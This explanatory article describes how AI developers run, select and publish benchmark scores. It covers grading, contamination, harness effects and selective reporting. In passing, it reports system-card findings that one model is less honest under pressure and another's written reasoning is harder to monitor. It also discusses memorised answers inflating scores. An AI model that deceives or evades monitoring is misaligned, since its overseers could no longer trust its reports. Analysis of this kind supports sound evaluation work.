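# AI developers' own benchmark scores and their warnings of memorised answers

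## What a benchmark score in a model announcement measures

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers and companies use to compare AI models. When a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google releases a model, it usually publishes a table of scores on a dozen or more benchmarks, covering areas such as programming, mathematics and office work. The company has normally run most of the tests itself. A first-party score is one that a developer produces and publishes for its own model. An independent evaluation is one run by a body that did not build the model, whoever paid for it.

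In 2026 some developers began warning, alongside some of their scores, that the model may have memorised part of the test. Knowing how a score is produced helps in judging such a warning. The programming benchmark SWE-bench is a good first example because its grading is simple and its tasks are public.

### One task from start to finish

Carlos Jimenez, John Yang and colleagues released SWE-bench in 2023. They built it from GitHub, a website that hosts much of the world's open-source code. A GitHub user who finds a fault in a program opens an "issue" that describes it. Another programmer then submits a change to the code, called a pull request, often with new tests to show that the fault is gone. The SWE-bench team collected issues and the pull requests that fixed them from 12 projects written in Python. They turned each pair into a task by restoring the code to its state before the fix.

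OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) includes a well-made example from sympy, a library for symbolic algebra. A user passed `(2*x)/(x-1)` to a function called `kernS`, which crashed because it used the variable `kern` before giving it a value. The issue is only a few lines long and consists of the input and the error message.

The model receives that text and the whole unfixed codebase. A language model only produces text, so it works through a harness (often called a "scaffold"), which is software that gives it tasks and tools, carries out its requests to open files or run commands, and returns the output. One common harness, SWE-Agent, has a viewer that shows 100 lines of a file at a time and a tool for searching a directory, according to Brand and Denain (2025) in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* When the model has finished, the harness collects its patch, a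 list of lines to remove and lines to add.

The harness grades the patch automatically by applying it and running two groups of tests that the model has not seen. The FAIL_TO_PASS tests fail on the old code and pass with the "gold patch", the original programmer's fix, which serves as the task's reference solution. For `kernS`, the new test checks that the function returns `2*x/(x-1)` when given the expression from the bug report. The PASS_TO_PASS tests passed before the fix and must still pass afterwards, which catches a patch that repairs one thing and breaks another. The model gets credit only if every test in both groups passes, but its patch need not resemble the gold patch.

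The score is the share of tasks that the model solves. A model may solve a task on one run and fail it on the next, so developers often make several attempts at each task and average them. With *N* tasks and *k* attempts at each, where *sᵢ* is the number of successful attempts at task *i*:

score = (1/*N*) × Σ (*sᵢ* / *k*)

Suppose a model makes five attempts at each of 500 tasks. It solves 300 every time, another 100 on two attempts out of five, and the remaining 100 never. Its average score is (300 + 100 × 0.4) / 500, or 68%. It has solved 80% of the tasks at least once, but 68% is the better guide to what a user would get from a single attempt. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.7*, a launch page from April 2026, gives a Terminal-Bench 2.0 benchmark score averaged in this way over five attempts per task.

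### Five benchmarks that recur in release tables

SWE-bench Verified is a selection of 500 SWE-bench tasks that OpenAI made with the original authors in August 2024. Many of the original tasks were unfair or impossible, so OpenAI had 93 Python developers review 1,699 of them. Three people reviewed each task, and one serious objection was enough to remove it, which eliminated 68.3% of them. The remaining tasks are mostly small repairs. Brand and Denain report that the reviewers expected an experienced engineer to need under 15 minutes for 39% of the tasks, and between 15 minutes and an hour for another 52%. Nearly half of the tasks come from a single project, the web framework Django. The correct answers, called gold patches, are all public in the projects' GitHub histories. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, as it explained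 in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

The data company Scale AI made SWE-bench Pro using much the same method on larger code changes. The reference solutions add about 120 lines of code across 5 files on average, according to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, an article about a rival benchmark. In SWE-bench Verified, the quickest fixes change about five lines. Release tables usually give scores for the 731 public tasks, whose answers anyone can look up. Scale AI also keeps a held-out set of tasks private so that developers cannot train on them. Leading models' scores on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. In the same article, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro because it had found faults in many of the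 tasks.

In Terminal-Bench, the model works at a command line, the text interface through which programmers control a computer. It gets a written instruction, such as to build a piece of software from its source code or configure a server, and an isolated environment to work in. Tests then check the final state of that environment. Researchers at Stanford University and the Laude Institute, a nonprofit, led the project. Version 2.0 has 89 tasks, so each is worth 1.1 percentage points. The tasks and their reference solutions are public. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5.5*, a page for a later model, reports that the older Claude Opus 5 scores about 52% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which is not comparable with a score on version 2.0.

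OSWorld-Verified tests whether a model can use a desktop computer as a person does. The model receives screenshots and responds with mouse clicks and keystrokes to complete tasks such as editing a spreadsheet or changing a browser setting. A script then checks the resulting file or setting. A team led from the University of Hong Kong published the original OSWorld, with 369 tasks, in 2024 and a repaired version, OSWorld-Verified, in 2025. The tasks and checking scripts are public. Each script shows the required end state, but not the series of clicks that leads there.

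FrontierMath is a set of original mathematics problems that Epoch AI, a research organisation, asked mathematicians to write. Each has a definite answer, such as a large number, that a program can check, and a model gets no credit for good reasoning that ends in a wrong answer. Tiers 1–3 range from very hard undergraduate mathematics to research level. Tier 4 is a smaller set of harder problems that can take specialists weeks. Epoch AI has published only a few samples and keeps the other problems and answers off the public internet, though OpenAI, which funded the work, has access to many of them.

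### Reading a release table

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on April 23, 2026. Newer models have replaced it, but the table in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) has most of the features that a reader will meet elsewhere. These are six of its rows, rearranged and without the columns for the more expensive "Pro" models:

| Benchmark | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
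| FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 | 47.6% | 51.7% | 43.8% | 36.9% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 27.1% | 35.4% | 22.9% | 16.7% |
| OSWorld-Verified | 75.0% | 78.7% | 78.0% | - |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 75.1% | 82.7% | 69.4% | 68.5% |
| Expert-SWE (Internal) | 68.5% | 73.1% | - | - |
| SWE-Bench Pro (Public) * | 57.7% | 58.6% | 64.3% | 54.2% |

GPT-5.5's 82.7% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 comes to about 74 of 89 tasks, against 67 for GPT-5.4. On OSWorld-Verified, GPT-5.5's lead over Claude Opus 4.7 is fewer than three tasks out of 369. The Tier 4 scores fit a set of 48 problems, in which case GPT-5.5 solved 17 (35.4%) and GPT-5.4 solved 13 (27.1%), so the eight-point gain comes from four problems.

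The standard error, √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*N*), roughly measures how much chance affects a score, where *p* is the score as a fraction and *N* is the number of tasks. It treats the tasks as a random sample of all the similar tasks the makers might have chosen. For GPT-5.5, it is about 7 points on Tier 4 and 1.8 points on SWE-bench Pro, where the model gained only 0.9 points over GPT-5.4. Two models tested on the same tasks share some of the sampling error, so the error on the gap between them can be smaller. OpenAI printed no error margins beside these scores. Anthropic did print them for Claude Opus 5.5, whose score on Terminal-Bench 4.0 has a standard error of 2.6 points.

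OpenAI's note on method covers only the GPT models. OpenAI ran them at "xhigh" reasoning effort, a setting for how much a model thinks before it answers, and in a research environment whose output may differ slightly from ChatGPT's. OpenAI probably took at least some of the Claude and Gemini figures from its rivals. The table gives Claude Opus 4.7 a score of 64.3% on SWE-bench Pro, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 makes a big leap in coding* reported the same score from Anthropic's launch a week earlier. Two companies that ran the 731 tasks separately would be unlikely to get scores that match to a tenth of a point.

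Developers copy scores from each other in both directions. The same article lists GPT-5.4 at 57.7% in the comparison with Claude, which is OpenAI's own number, and Anthropic states in a footnote that it used the best reported results for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. This is not underhand, since a rival's own figure is often the most flattering one available. But a copied score was obtained under the rival's test conditions, which may be different. *How OpenAI's recently released GPT-5.5 stacks up with Anthropic's gated Claude Mythos* (Buntz, 2026) points out that on Terminal-Bench 2.0, OpenAI used a harness based on its Codex programming tool and Anthropic used one called Terminus-2. Some of the difference between two models' scores may therefore be due to the harnesses.

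A few rows come from outside both companies. OpenAI credits Scale AI with the results on MCP Atlas, a test of tool use. In the notes for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic credits the software company Zapier with running AutomationBench. It also marks the figures for OpenAI's models on Terminal-Bench 4.0 "as reported by OpenAI". Labels like these let readers distinguish the scores a developer measured itself from those it took from others.

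Expert-SWE, the row marked "Internal", is OpenAI's private programming benchmark. OpenAI estimates that its tasks would take a human a median of about 20 hours. The row has only a dash for each of the two rivals, and heise online's *OpenAI introduces GPT-5.5* cited it as an example of how limited the comparison is. The benchmark can show progress from one OpenAI model to the next, provided one trusts OpenAI's tasks and grading, which outsiders cannot inspect. Keeping the benchmark private keeps its answers off the internet, but Expert-SWE is still not fully a held-out set, because the company that trains the model also holds the answers.

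The percentages measure different things in different rows. GDPval, a benchmark of professional work across 44 occupations, has the label "wins or ties". GPT-5.5's score of 84.9% means that graders judged its work at least as good as a human professional's in 84.9% of comparisons. In one row on very long documents, the figure in the Claude Opus 4.7 column is for the older Claude Opus 4.6, as a small label beside it indicates.

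SWE-bench Pro is the only programming test in the table on which GPT-5.5 trails Claude. OpenAI marks it with an asterisk and warns in a one-line note that labs have seen evidence of memorisation on this test.

### Contamination and memorisation

Contamination and memorisation are different, though people often use the words interchangeably. Contamination is the presence of benchmark questions or answers in a model's training data. Memorisation occurs when the model reproduces an answer from that data instead of working it out.

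SWE-bench Verified is almost certainly contaminated, because it consists of public code and developers train their models on large amounts of public code. Half of its issues date from 2020 or earlier, and Brand and Denain consider it safe to assume that all current models have trained on the projects involved, and probably on the issues themselves. Even so, a model may have retained nothing useful about a particular fix, since a five-line change to Django, for example, is a tiny part of the training data.

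A model's output can show that it has memorised an answer. When OpenAI tested Google's Gemini 3 Flash, the model needed only the identification number of a Django task to produce details of the bug report and the gold patch, including the line numbers of the change. A model could not deduce those details from an identification number, however well it programs, so it must have seen them in training.

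Many cases fall between these two. OpenAI compares contamination to giving students an exam's questions and answers beforehand, since even those who don't memorise the answers will do better than students who never saw them. A model might likewise recall which file a fix belongs in, or what the original programmer called a new function, and write the rest itself. Its score would then overstate its skill, even if no line of its patch matched the gold patch.

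Independent evaluation does not by itself solve the problem of memorised answers. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, runs SWE-bench Pro on its own equipment. Its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reports that CAIS reproduced OpenAI's published numbers for GPT-5.4 with the same Codex harness. That is good evidence that OpenAI ran the test as described and reported the result correctly. But a model that had seen the answers in training would score just as well in CAIS's run as in OpenAI's.

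## Why AI developers test their own models and publish the scores

Hardly anyone outside the company has access to a model before its release, so most of the first scores come from the developer. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations of Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 in-house, according to its *System Card* (2026). Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can buy access to Fable, which blocks some requests about cybersecurity and biology. Mythos has looser safeguards, and Anthropic offers it only to people and organisations it has vetted.

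Outsiders sometimes test a model before the public can use it, but only if the developer lets them. Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) gives results on a programming benchmark that Mercor, a data company, ran before the launch. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, notes in *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) that it scored a Google model while only selected users could try it.

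Some versions never become public. Anthropic gave the earlier Mythos 5 only to a small number of trusted partners, and it tests "helpful-only" versions that have no safeguards. It has also said that outsiders cannot use its public interface to reproduce some of its long-context results (scores on very long documents).

Even a model on general sale can be hard to test. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because its safeguards could pass a request to a weaker model. On one benchmark, ProgramBench, the rate of this fallback was 100%, so a tester would have learned little about Fable 5 itself.

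Testing is also expensive. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* reports an average cost of $26.54 per task for running the model at its highest reasoning effort on the firm's Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks. At that rate, five attempts at each of 500 tasks would cost about $66,000. A developer runs the model on computers it already owns or rents and does not pay its own list price.

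### Safety thresholds and disclosure law

Developers also need some measurements for their own safety policies. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets capability thresholds, called "High" and "Critical", for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. The threshold a model reaches determines which safeguards it needs, so OpenAI has to test a model before releasing it. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) groups its evaluations by the threshold they help to assess.

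GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI tested the model without its usual safeguards, because a model that refuses to write attacks would score low even if it were capable of them. The publicly released version refuses to write such attacks.

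Anthropic's equivalent is its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers to disclose some of this work. Its strictest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. When these developers release a new frontier model, they must publish a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk, including the results, and describe how much outside evaluators were involved.

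In the European Union, companies can sign a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories with the most capable models must send the EU's AI Office a detailed report on their evaluations. The public may see only a summary. Anthropic uses a single compliance framework for both regimes.

Both sets of rules deal with severe risks, and neither requires a developer to publish a SWE-bench score or disclose how many benchmarks it ran but left out of its launch table. Publishing scores for programming, mathematics and office work is largely voluntary.

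### The commercial use of scores

Published scores help developers sell their models. When OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, 2026, it advertised that the model scored 5.5 points higher than Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, at 5% of the cost. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) repeated the comparison the same day.

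Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 eight days earlier, and *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) appeared on the technology site VentureBeat within an hour of the announcement. The article bases its advice to business customers on a figure from Anthropic's system card, an average of $6.72 per task on the programming benchmark FrontierCode 2.0. A developer that publishes its own scores can therefore shape coverage on launch day, when few outside results exist.

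### How selection works without a false score

A table can contain only correct numbers and still give a flattering picture, because the developer chooses the benchmarks, the rivals and the settings. It can also change the benchmarks from one release to the next. OpenAI's tables for GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and GPT-6 Astra in September differ a good deal:

| Area | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
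| Programming | SWE-bench Pro, Terminal-Bench 2.0, Expert-SWE (internal) | Terminal-Bench 4.0, DeepSWE, FrontierCode, database migration (internal), an outside index |
| Computer use | OSWorld-Verified | OSWorld 2.0, Agents' Last Exam, ScreenSpot-Pro |
| Mathematics | FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 and Tier 4 | FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2) |
| Long documents | Graphwalks (4 rows), MRCR (8 rows) | MRCR (2 rows) |

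GDPval, which compares models with human professionals, and MMMU Pro, which asks questions about images, are also gone. Many of the changes have innocent reasons. OpenAI had found faults in SWE-bench Pro, and FrontierMath's easier tiers add little information about a model that scores 97.6% on the hardest one.

The rows OpenAI was losing disappeared from its table about as often as the rows it was winning, which is weak evidence that it was not hiding bad results. In the April table, 24 rows had a score for a rival company's model. GPT-5.5 trailed on 11 of them, and seven of those were missing in September. It led on the other 13, and eight of those were missing. These counts treat a new version of a benchmark as the same benchmark. The evidence is weak because we don't know how GPT-6 Astra would have scored on the missing rows.

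OpenAI also included some unflattering results in its table. A Claude model beats GPT-6 Astra in five of them, including on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.0% and GPT-6 Astra scored 57.2%.

Anthropic made different choices at about the same time. Its September system card still has a section on SWE-bench Pro but none on MMMU-Pro or FrontierMath, although OpenAI's table lists Fable 5.1 at 87.8% on FrontierMath Tier 4.

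By November the lists had changed again. The benchmarks that OpenAI cited for GPT-6.2 include Terminal-Bench-Science, the Vals Science Index, FrontierCode 2.0 and a test of legal assignments, according to Newsroom America. None of these was in the table for GPT-5.5 seven months earlier. Anthropic's table for Fable 5.2 has fourteen benchmarks, including FrontierCode 2.0, FrontierSWE v2, AutomationBench and the Remote Labor Index, which uses real freelance jobs. The lists change so much that a reader can seldom follow one benchmark through a year of releases.

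A developer can also write the test. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) claims state-of-the-art performance on tasks for personal and professional agents. On MemoryBench, Meta's internal benchmark, the company's chart puts Muse Wonder first with 85.6, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 (81.5) and GPT-6 Astra (81.4). The Stochastic Parrot's *Meta's Chart Has Muse Wonder 4.1 Points Ahead on Its Own Benchmark* (2026), an article from a machine-run website, points out that Meta's description does not give the number of test items. If each item is either right or wrong, the standard error of Muse Wonder's score would be about 3.5 points with 100 items, and a lead of 4.1 points could be luck. With 1,000 items, the standard error would be about 1.1 points, and the lead probably would not be luck.

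Of the 40 rows in OpenAI's tables for GPT-6 Astra, 13 have no score for any other company's model. OpenAI sometimes had a good reason to omit a rival, as when it left Claude Fable out of three biology and chemistry benchmarks because the model refuses most of the questions. The only Google model in the tables is Gemini 3.8 Flash, which belongs to a lighter class of model and has scores in eight rows. It was still a stronger rival than Google's larger model, which was older and scored 30 on Artificial Analysis's index, compared with 41 for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

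Anthropic's table for Fable 5.2 also has gaps. Vonk (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.2 is out*, counted seven rows with a dash instead of a score for GPT-6 Astra or Google's Gemini 4 Carbon.

OpenAI ran every test of its own models at one level of reasoning effort for GPT-5.5, but for GPT-6 Astra it reported the highest score at any effort level. Franzen notes that in Anthropic's comparison on FrontierCode 2.0, Fable 5.2 ran at "Xhigh" effort and Gemini 4 Carbon at "Medium".

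The column heading may also not match the model that took the test. Vonk found that the cybersecurity and biology scores in the Fable 5.2 column belong to Mythos 5.2, which most customers cannot buy. In two rows, OpenAI's figures for a rival's model, Claude Fable, also come from Mythos.

### Counting wins

These choices affect any count of wins. In April 2026, Anthropic published a system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released. R&D World's *Mythos leads 17 of 18 published comparisons* compared Anthropic's score for the model in each row with the best competing score Anthropic listed there. Mythos led in 17 rows, by a median of 13.1 points.

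If two models are equally good and each has an even chance of winning any benchmark, the probability that a particular one wins at least 17 of 18 is about 1 in 14,000. But a company that ran 40 benchmarks would win about 20 of them by luck, and could then publish a table showing 17 wins and one loss.

There is no evidence that Anthropic reported only the benchmarks that favoured its model, and the leads are large enough that selection is unlikely to explain the whole result. If the models were nearly tied, picking the benchmarks where one happened to score higher would mostly produce small leads. Selection could still make a strong but uneven model seem to lead everywhere.

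Franzen found that one of the two new Claude models led on 13 of the 15 score lines in Anthropic's November table. A rival company led on one line, a test of business automation, and Anthropic's own Opus 5.5, which costs half as much as Fable 5.2, led on the other. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, drawing on both the announcement and the system card, names a second test on which Opus 5.5 beats Fable 5.2, GDPval-AA. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, describes both sets of charts as "chosen". Vonk found only one line in the launch table where Opus 5.5 beats Fable 5.2, so GDPval-AA was evidently not in it.

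### Evidence from a public leaderboard

Outsiders cannot see the scores a company leaves out of a release table. A public leaderboard leaves more evidence, which Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) used in *The Leaderboard Illusion* to study selective reporting on Chatbot Arena. Visitors to the site type in a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores, giving more credit for beating a strong opponent. A model with a 100-point lead over another should beat it about 64% of the time.

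The team collected records of two million contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. From January to March 2025, they also sampled contests on the live site to find unreleased models that companies were testing under false names. They found 10 from Google and 27 from Meta, which was soon to release its Llama 4 models. A company could test many versions in private, publish only the best one's score and withdraw the rest.

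Picking the best version raises the score even if all the versions are equally good. A measured score is a model's true strength plus some luck, and the highest of several scores has probably had good luck. For *N* versions with measured scores *b₁* to *b_N*, the expected value of the highest is greater than that of any one chosen in advance:

E[max(*b₁*, …, *b_N*)] > E[*bₖ*]

Singh and colleagues tried this on the real site by submitting two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, each with a margin of error of about 20 points, and four other models ranked between them. When the team submitted two different versions of a larger model, the versions scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

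The paper is less clear about how much a company could gain. It gives inconsistent figures, about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. The identical copies allow a rough estimate. If their margins of error are the usual 95% intervals, the standard error is about 11 points, and the best of 27 identical copies would score about 22 points too high on average. Any gain beyond that would have to come from real differences between versions, and choosing the version people like best is ordinary product development.

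LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, said that the paper's analysis contained errors and that companies submitting fewer models were not treated unfairly, because every company is free to submit more. Equal access does not answer the statistical point, since the best of many scores is inflated even if every company can submit many models. It does matter that many of the paper's authors work for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. They disclose this, and say that the study grew out of their own experience of submitting models.

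A second benefit of private testing is that each version collects users' prompts. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the site's data. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mixture from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test that closely tracks the leaderboard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The model improved little on other tasks.

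The statistical part of the argument also applies to release tables. If a developer runs a benchmark at five equally good effort settings, and luck moves each score by about one point, the highest score will be about 1.2 points too high on average. That is much smaller than most leads developers advertise, but larger than GPT-5.5's 0.9-point gain over GPT-5.4 on SWE-bench Pro. A developer could raise its score further by also choosing among many versions of a model. Anthropic limits that possibility by stating that its results come from the final version unless it specifies otherwise.

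### Marketing and detail

Critics see the tables as marketing. Vonk writes that "the vendor holds the ruler" and adds that all fourteen rows for Fable 5.2 are Anthropic's own measurements. That may be slightly overstated, since Anthropic credited Zapier with running AutomationBench for Opus 5.5. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's claims under the heading "The Official Pitch" and expects most users to notice little difference between Fable 5.2 and the cheaper Opus 5.5. But Mowshowitz also cites one of Anthropic's rows, the rise from 17.9% to 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, as evidence that the new model can do work that was previously impossible.

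Others value the long documents published with the tables. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, starts its assessment from the system card, which is more than 200 pages long. Such documents include findings that advertising would usually leave out. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, and OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

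The details published with headline scores can also correct them. On a test built from recent browser flaws, OpenAI reports 39.0% for GPT-6 Astra and 5.5% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. According to a footnote, a limit on the number of turns lowered Sol's score, which rose to 11.5% when the model hit fewer limits.

Readers can make a similar correction using Anthropic's figures for FrontierCode 2.0. Fable 5.2 has a headline score of 49.1%, 6.3 points ahead of GPT-6 Astra. At the "High" setting, which costs $6.72 per task, it scores 45.3%, and its lead shrinks to 2.5 points. At "Max", the most expensive setting, it costs $44.70 per task and scores below 49.1%.

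## How the test setup changes the score

Besides reasoning effort, a tester running a benchmark chooses the harness, the time limit, the memory and processors available for each task, the number of attempts and often the grader. Testers usually also limit the number of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Any of these choices can change the score of the same model, sometimes by ten points or more.

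Terminal-Bench is the best case to study, because several organisations have run the same models on it. These are published scores for two OpenAI models:

| Model | Test | Run by | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Version 2.0 | OpenAI | Codex-based | 75.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | Version 2.0 | Anthropic | Codex | 68.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | With 2.1 fixes and 4-hour limits | Anthropic | Codex | 75.3% |
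| GPT-5.5 | Version 2.0 | OpenAI | Codex-based | 82.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | Version 2.1 | The benchmark's maintainers | mini-SWE-agent | 81% |
| GPT-5.5 | Version 2.1 | Anthropic | mini-SWE-agent | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | Version 2.1 | Not stated | Codex | 83.4% |

OpenAI's and Anthropic's scores for GPT-5.4 on Terminal-Bench 2.0 are 6.8 points apart, although both companies used a form of Codex. The cause is unclear. OpenAI ran its tests at xhigh effort, while Anthropic gives no effort level for its run. In May, Terminal-Bench (2026) released version 2.1, which repairs 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0.

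The maintainers and Anthropic both tested GPT-5.5 with the same harness at the same effort level, but their results were two points apart. That is a difference of about nine successes in 445 trials, with five attempts at each of 89 tasks.

### The harness

A harness determines what the model sees of the computer, how much of its earlier work stays in view, and how it issues commands. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) compared the same model's scores in different harnesses on the public Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard. Among the 20 models with results in at least three harnesses, the median gap between a model's scores in its best and worst harnesses was 13.6 points, and 14 models had a gap of at least 10 points.

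Claude Opus 4.6 scored 58.0% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own programming tool, and 76.4% in an outside harness called Meta-Harness. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 59.4% in Google's Gemini CLI and 80.2% in TongAgents. A developer's own harness does not always give its model the highest score. These were not controlled experiments, and the teams that submitted results may also have used different prompts and budgets, which could explain some of the spread.

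The public logs suggest why one harness gets more out of a model than another. In a typical trial, Meta-Harness passed about 755,000 input tokens to Opus 4.6, while Terminus-2, the benchmark's baseline harness, passed about 79,000. Meta-Harness also ran out of time in fewer trials (7.9% compared with 18.2%). But a larger harness doesn't always score much higher. On SWE-bench Verified, mini-SWE-agent, about 100 lines of Python, scored 76.8% with Claude Opus 4.5. OpenHands, a much more elaborate harness, scored 77.6%.

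The tools in a harness can matter as much as its design. In BenchCAD, a model writes code to reproduce a three-dimensional part from pictures, and the overlap between the two shapes is scored from 0 to 1. In Anthropic's test on a sample of 1,000 parts, Claude Mythos 5 scored 0.379 without tools and 0.650 when it could run Python and check its own drawing before submitting it.

Anthropic switched its Terminal-Bench harness from Terminus-2 to mini-SWE-agent in June 2026, when it released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It switched because Terminus-2 had 2.7 times as many timeouts as mini-SWE-agent at xhigh effort. Terminus-2 runs commands through a program called tmux, and the way it waits for each command wastes time.

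The switch to mini-SWE-agent seems to have helped Anthropic's model more than OpenAI's. On version 2.1, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 74.6% and GPT-5.5 scored 78.2%, according to jc-aiwiki, which copies the table from Anthropic's earlier system card for Opus 4.8. AI/ML API's *Claude Opus 4.8* identifies the harness as Terminus-2. With mini-SWE-agent, Anthropic measured 82.7% for Opus 4.8 and 83% for GPT-5.5, narrowing the gap from 3.6 points to 0.3. The comparison is rough because effort levels may also have changed.

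Anthropic had a sound technical reason to switch, and in its summary table it gave GPT-5.5 the higher Codex figure of 83.4%. But a developer that chooses the harness can choose one that suits its own model. Independent evaluators often avoid this by running every model in one standard setup. Epoch AI reports a separate Terminal-Bench result for each pairing of model and harness.

### Time limits

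Each task in Terminal-Bench 2.0 has a time limit, so a model can fail a task it is able to do if the model or its harness is slow, or if the servers that run it are busy. Anthropic notes that a model on slower servers completes fewer steps before time runs out. Anthropic therefore tested Claude Mythos Preview on the same kind of service that customers use, rather than a specially fast one.

In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran 19 combinations of model and harness on the benchmark before and after its repair for version 2.1, which Buchanan also led. They found that more than half of all failed trials had ended in a timeout. The share was 68% in Claude Code and 18% in Gemini CLI. A timed-out trial can still pass, because the tests run on whatever the model has left behind, and 11.8% of them did.

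The team then gave some of the models up to 32 times the normal time limit. Under the normal limit, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in Codex than in Terminus-2, and the extra time closed most of that gap. For GPT-5.4 mini, a gap of about 30 points shrank to 5. Most of Codex's advantage was therefore speed. That speed would still help a user who needs an answer quickly, but the advantage shows little about which problems the model can solve.

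Anthropic reported two scores for Mythos Preview, and the second reflects both extra time and repaired tasks. The model scored 82% on version 2.0 under the standard limits. It scored 92.1% with the 2.1 fixes and a four-hour limit, roughly four times the usual allowance. The same changes raised GPT-5.4's score from 68.3% to 75.3%.

Buchanan and colleagues' data give a rough idea of how much the repairs contributed. Under the normal time limits, the line that best fits their 19 pairs of scores is:

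score on 2.1 = 2.1 + 1.04 × score on 2.0

For a model at 82%, this predicts a rise to about 87.4%, a little over half of Mythos Preview's gain. The extra time would account for the rest. The estimate is rough because individual results were far from the line. Opus 4.6 in Claude Code gained over 7 points more than predicted, and GPT-5.4 in Codex gained less than predicted.

The size of Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.4 depends heavily on which pair of scores is compared. The lead is 6.9 points using each company's own score on version 2.0, 13.7 points using Anthropic's measurements of both models, and 16.8 points with the fixes and the longer time limit. Anthropic used the first pair in its summary table, which gives its own model the smallest lead of the three. The four-hour run would not qualify for the public leaderboard, whose rules forbid changes to the time, memory or processor limits.

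The maintainers have since removed most of this problem by giving every task in Terminal-Bench 4.0 an eight-hour limit, which the strongest models rarely or never reach.

### Memory and processors

Anthropic ran the experiment described in *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* after finding that its scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 did not match the official leaderboard. Up to 6% of the benchmark's tasks were failing because of errors in the computing system. Most of these errors had nothing to do with the model's ability.

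Each task runs in a container, an isolated environment with its own share of a computer's memory and processors. The software that manages containers has one setting for the amount it guarantees and another for the amount at which it shuts the container down. Terminal-Bench recommends one figure per task, and Anthropic had used it for both settings. A brief spike in memory use could then kill a task that might have succeeded. The service behind the official leaderboard allowed such spikes.

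Anthropic ran the benchmark with the same Claude model, harness and tasks under six resource settings, from strict enforcement of the recommended figures (1×) to no upper limit. The rate of system errors fell from 5.8% at 1× to 2.1% at 3× and 0.5% with no limit.

Between 1× and 3×, the model's score hardly changed (p = 0.40, so chance alone would often produce a difference this large). Most of the tasks that crashed at 1× would have failed anyway. Between 3× and no limit, the score rose by almost 4 points, while system errors fell by only another 1.6 points. The model was now completing tasks by methods that the tighter limits had ruled out. The unlimited setup scored 6 points higher than the strict one (p < 0.01).

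For example, on a task that involves fitting a Bayesian network, a type of statistical model, some AI models start by installing a large set of standard data-science packages. That works with plenty of memory, but under a tight limit the container runs out of memory during the installation, before the model has written any of its solution. Other models write the mathematics themselves using only Python's built-in library and can succeed under either setting, so a tight limit favours models that use less memory.

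The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory. Anthropic ran 227 problems ten times each and found that quintupling the usual memory raised the score by 1.54 points. It also noticed that scores varied with the time of day, probably because its servers were busier at some hours, but did not measure this. The main experiment used only Claude models, so it does not show how often a change in memory would reverse the ranking of two companies' models.

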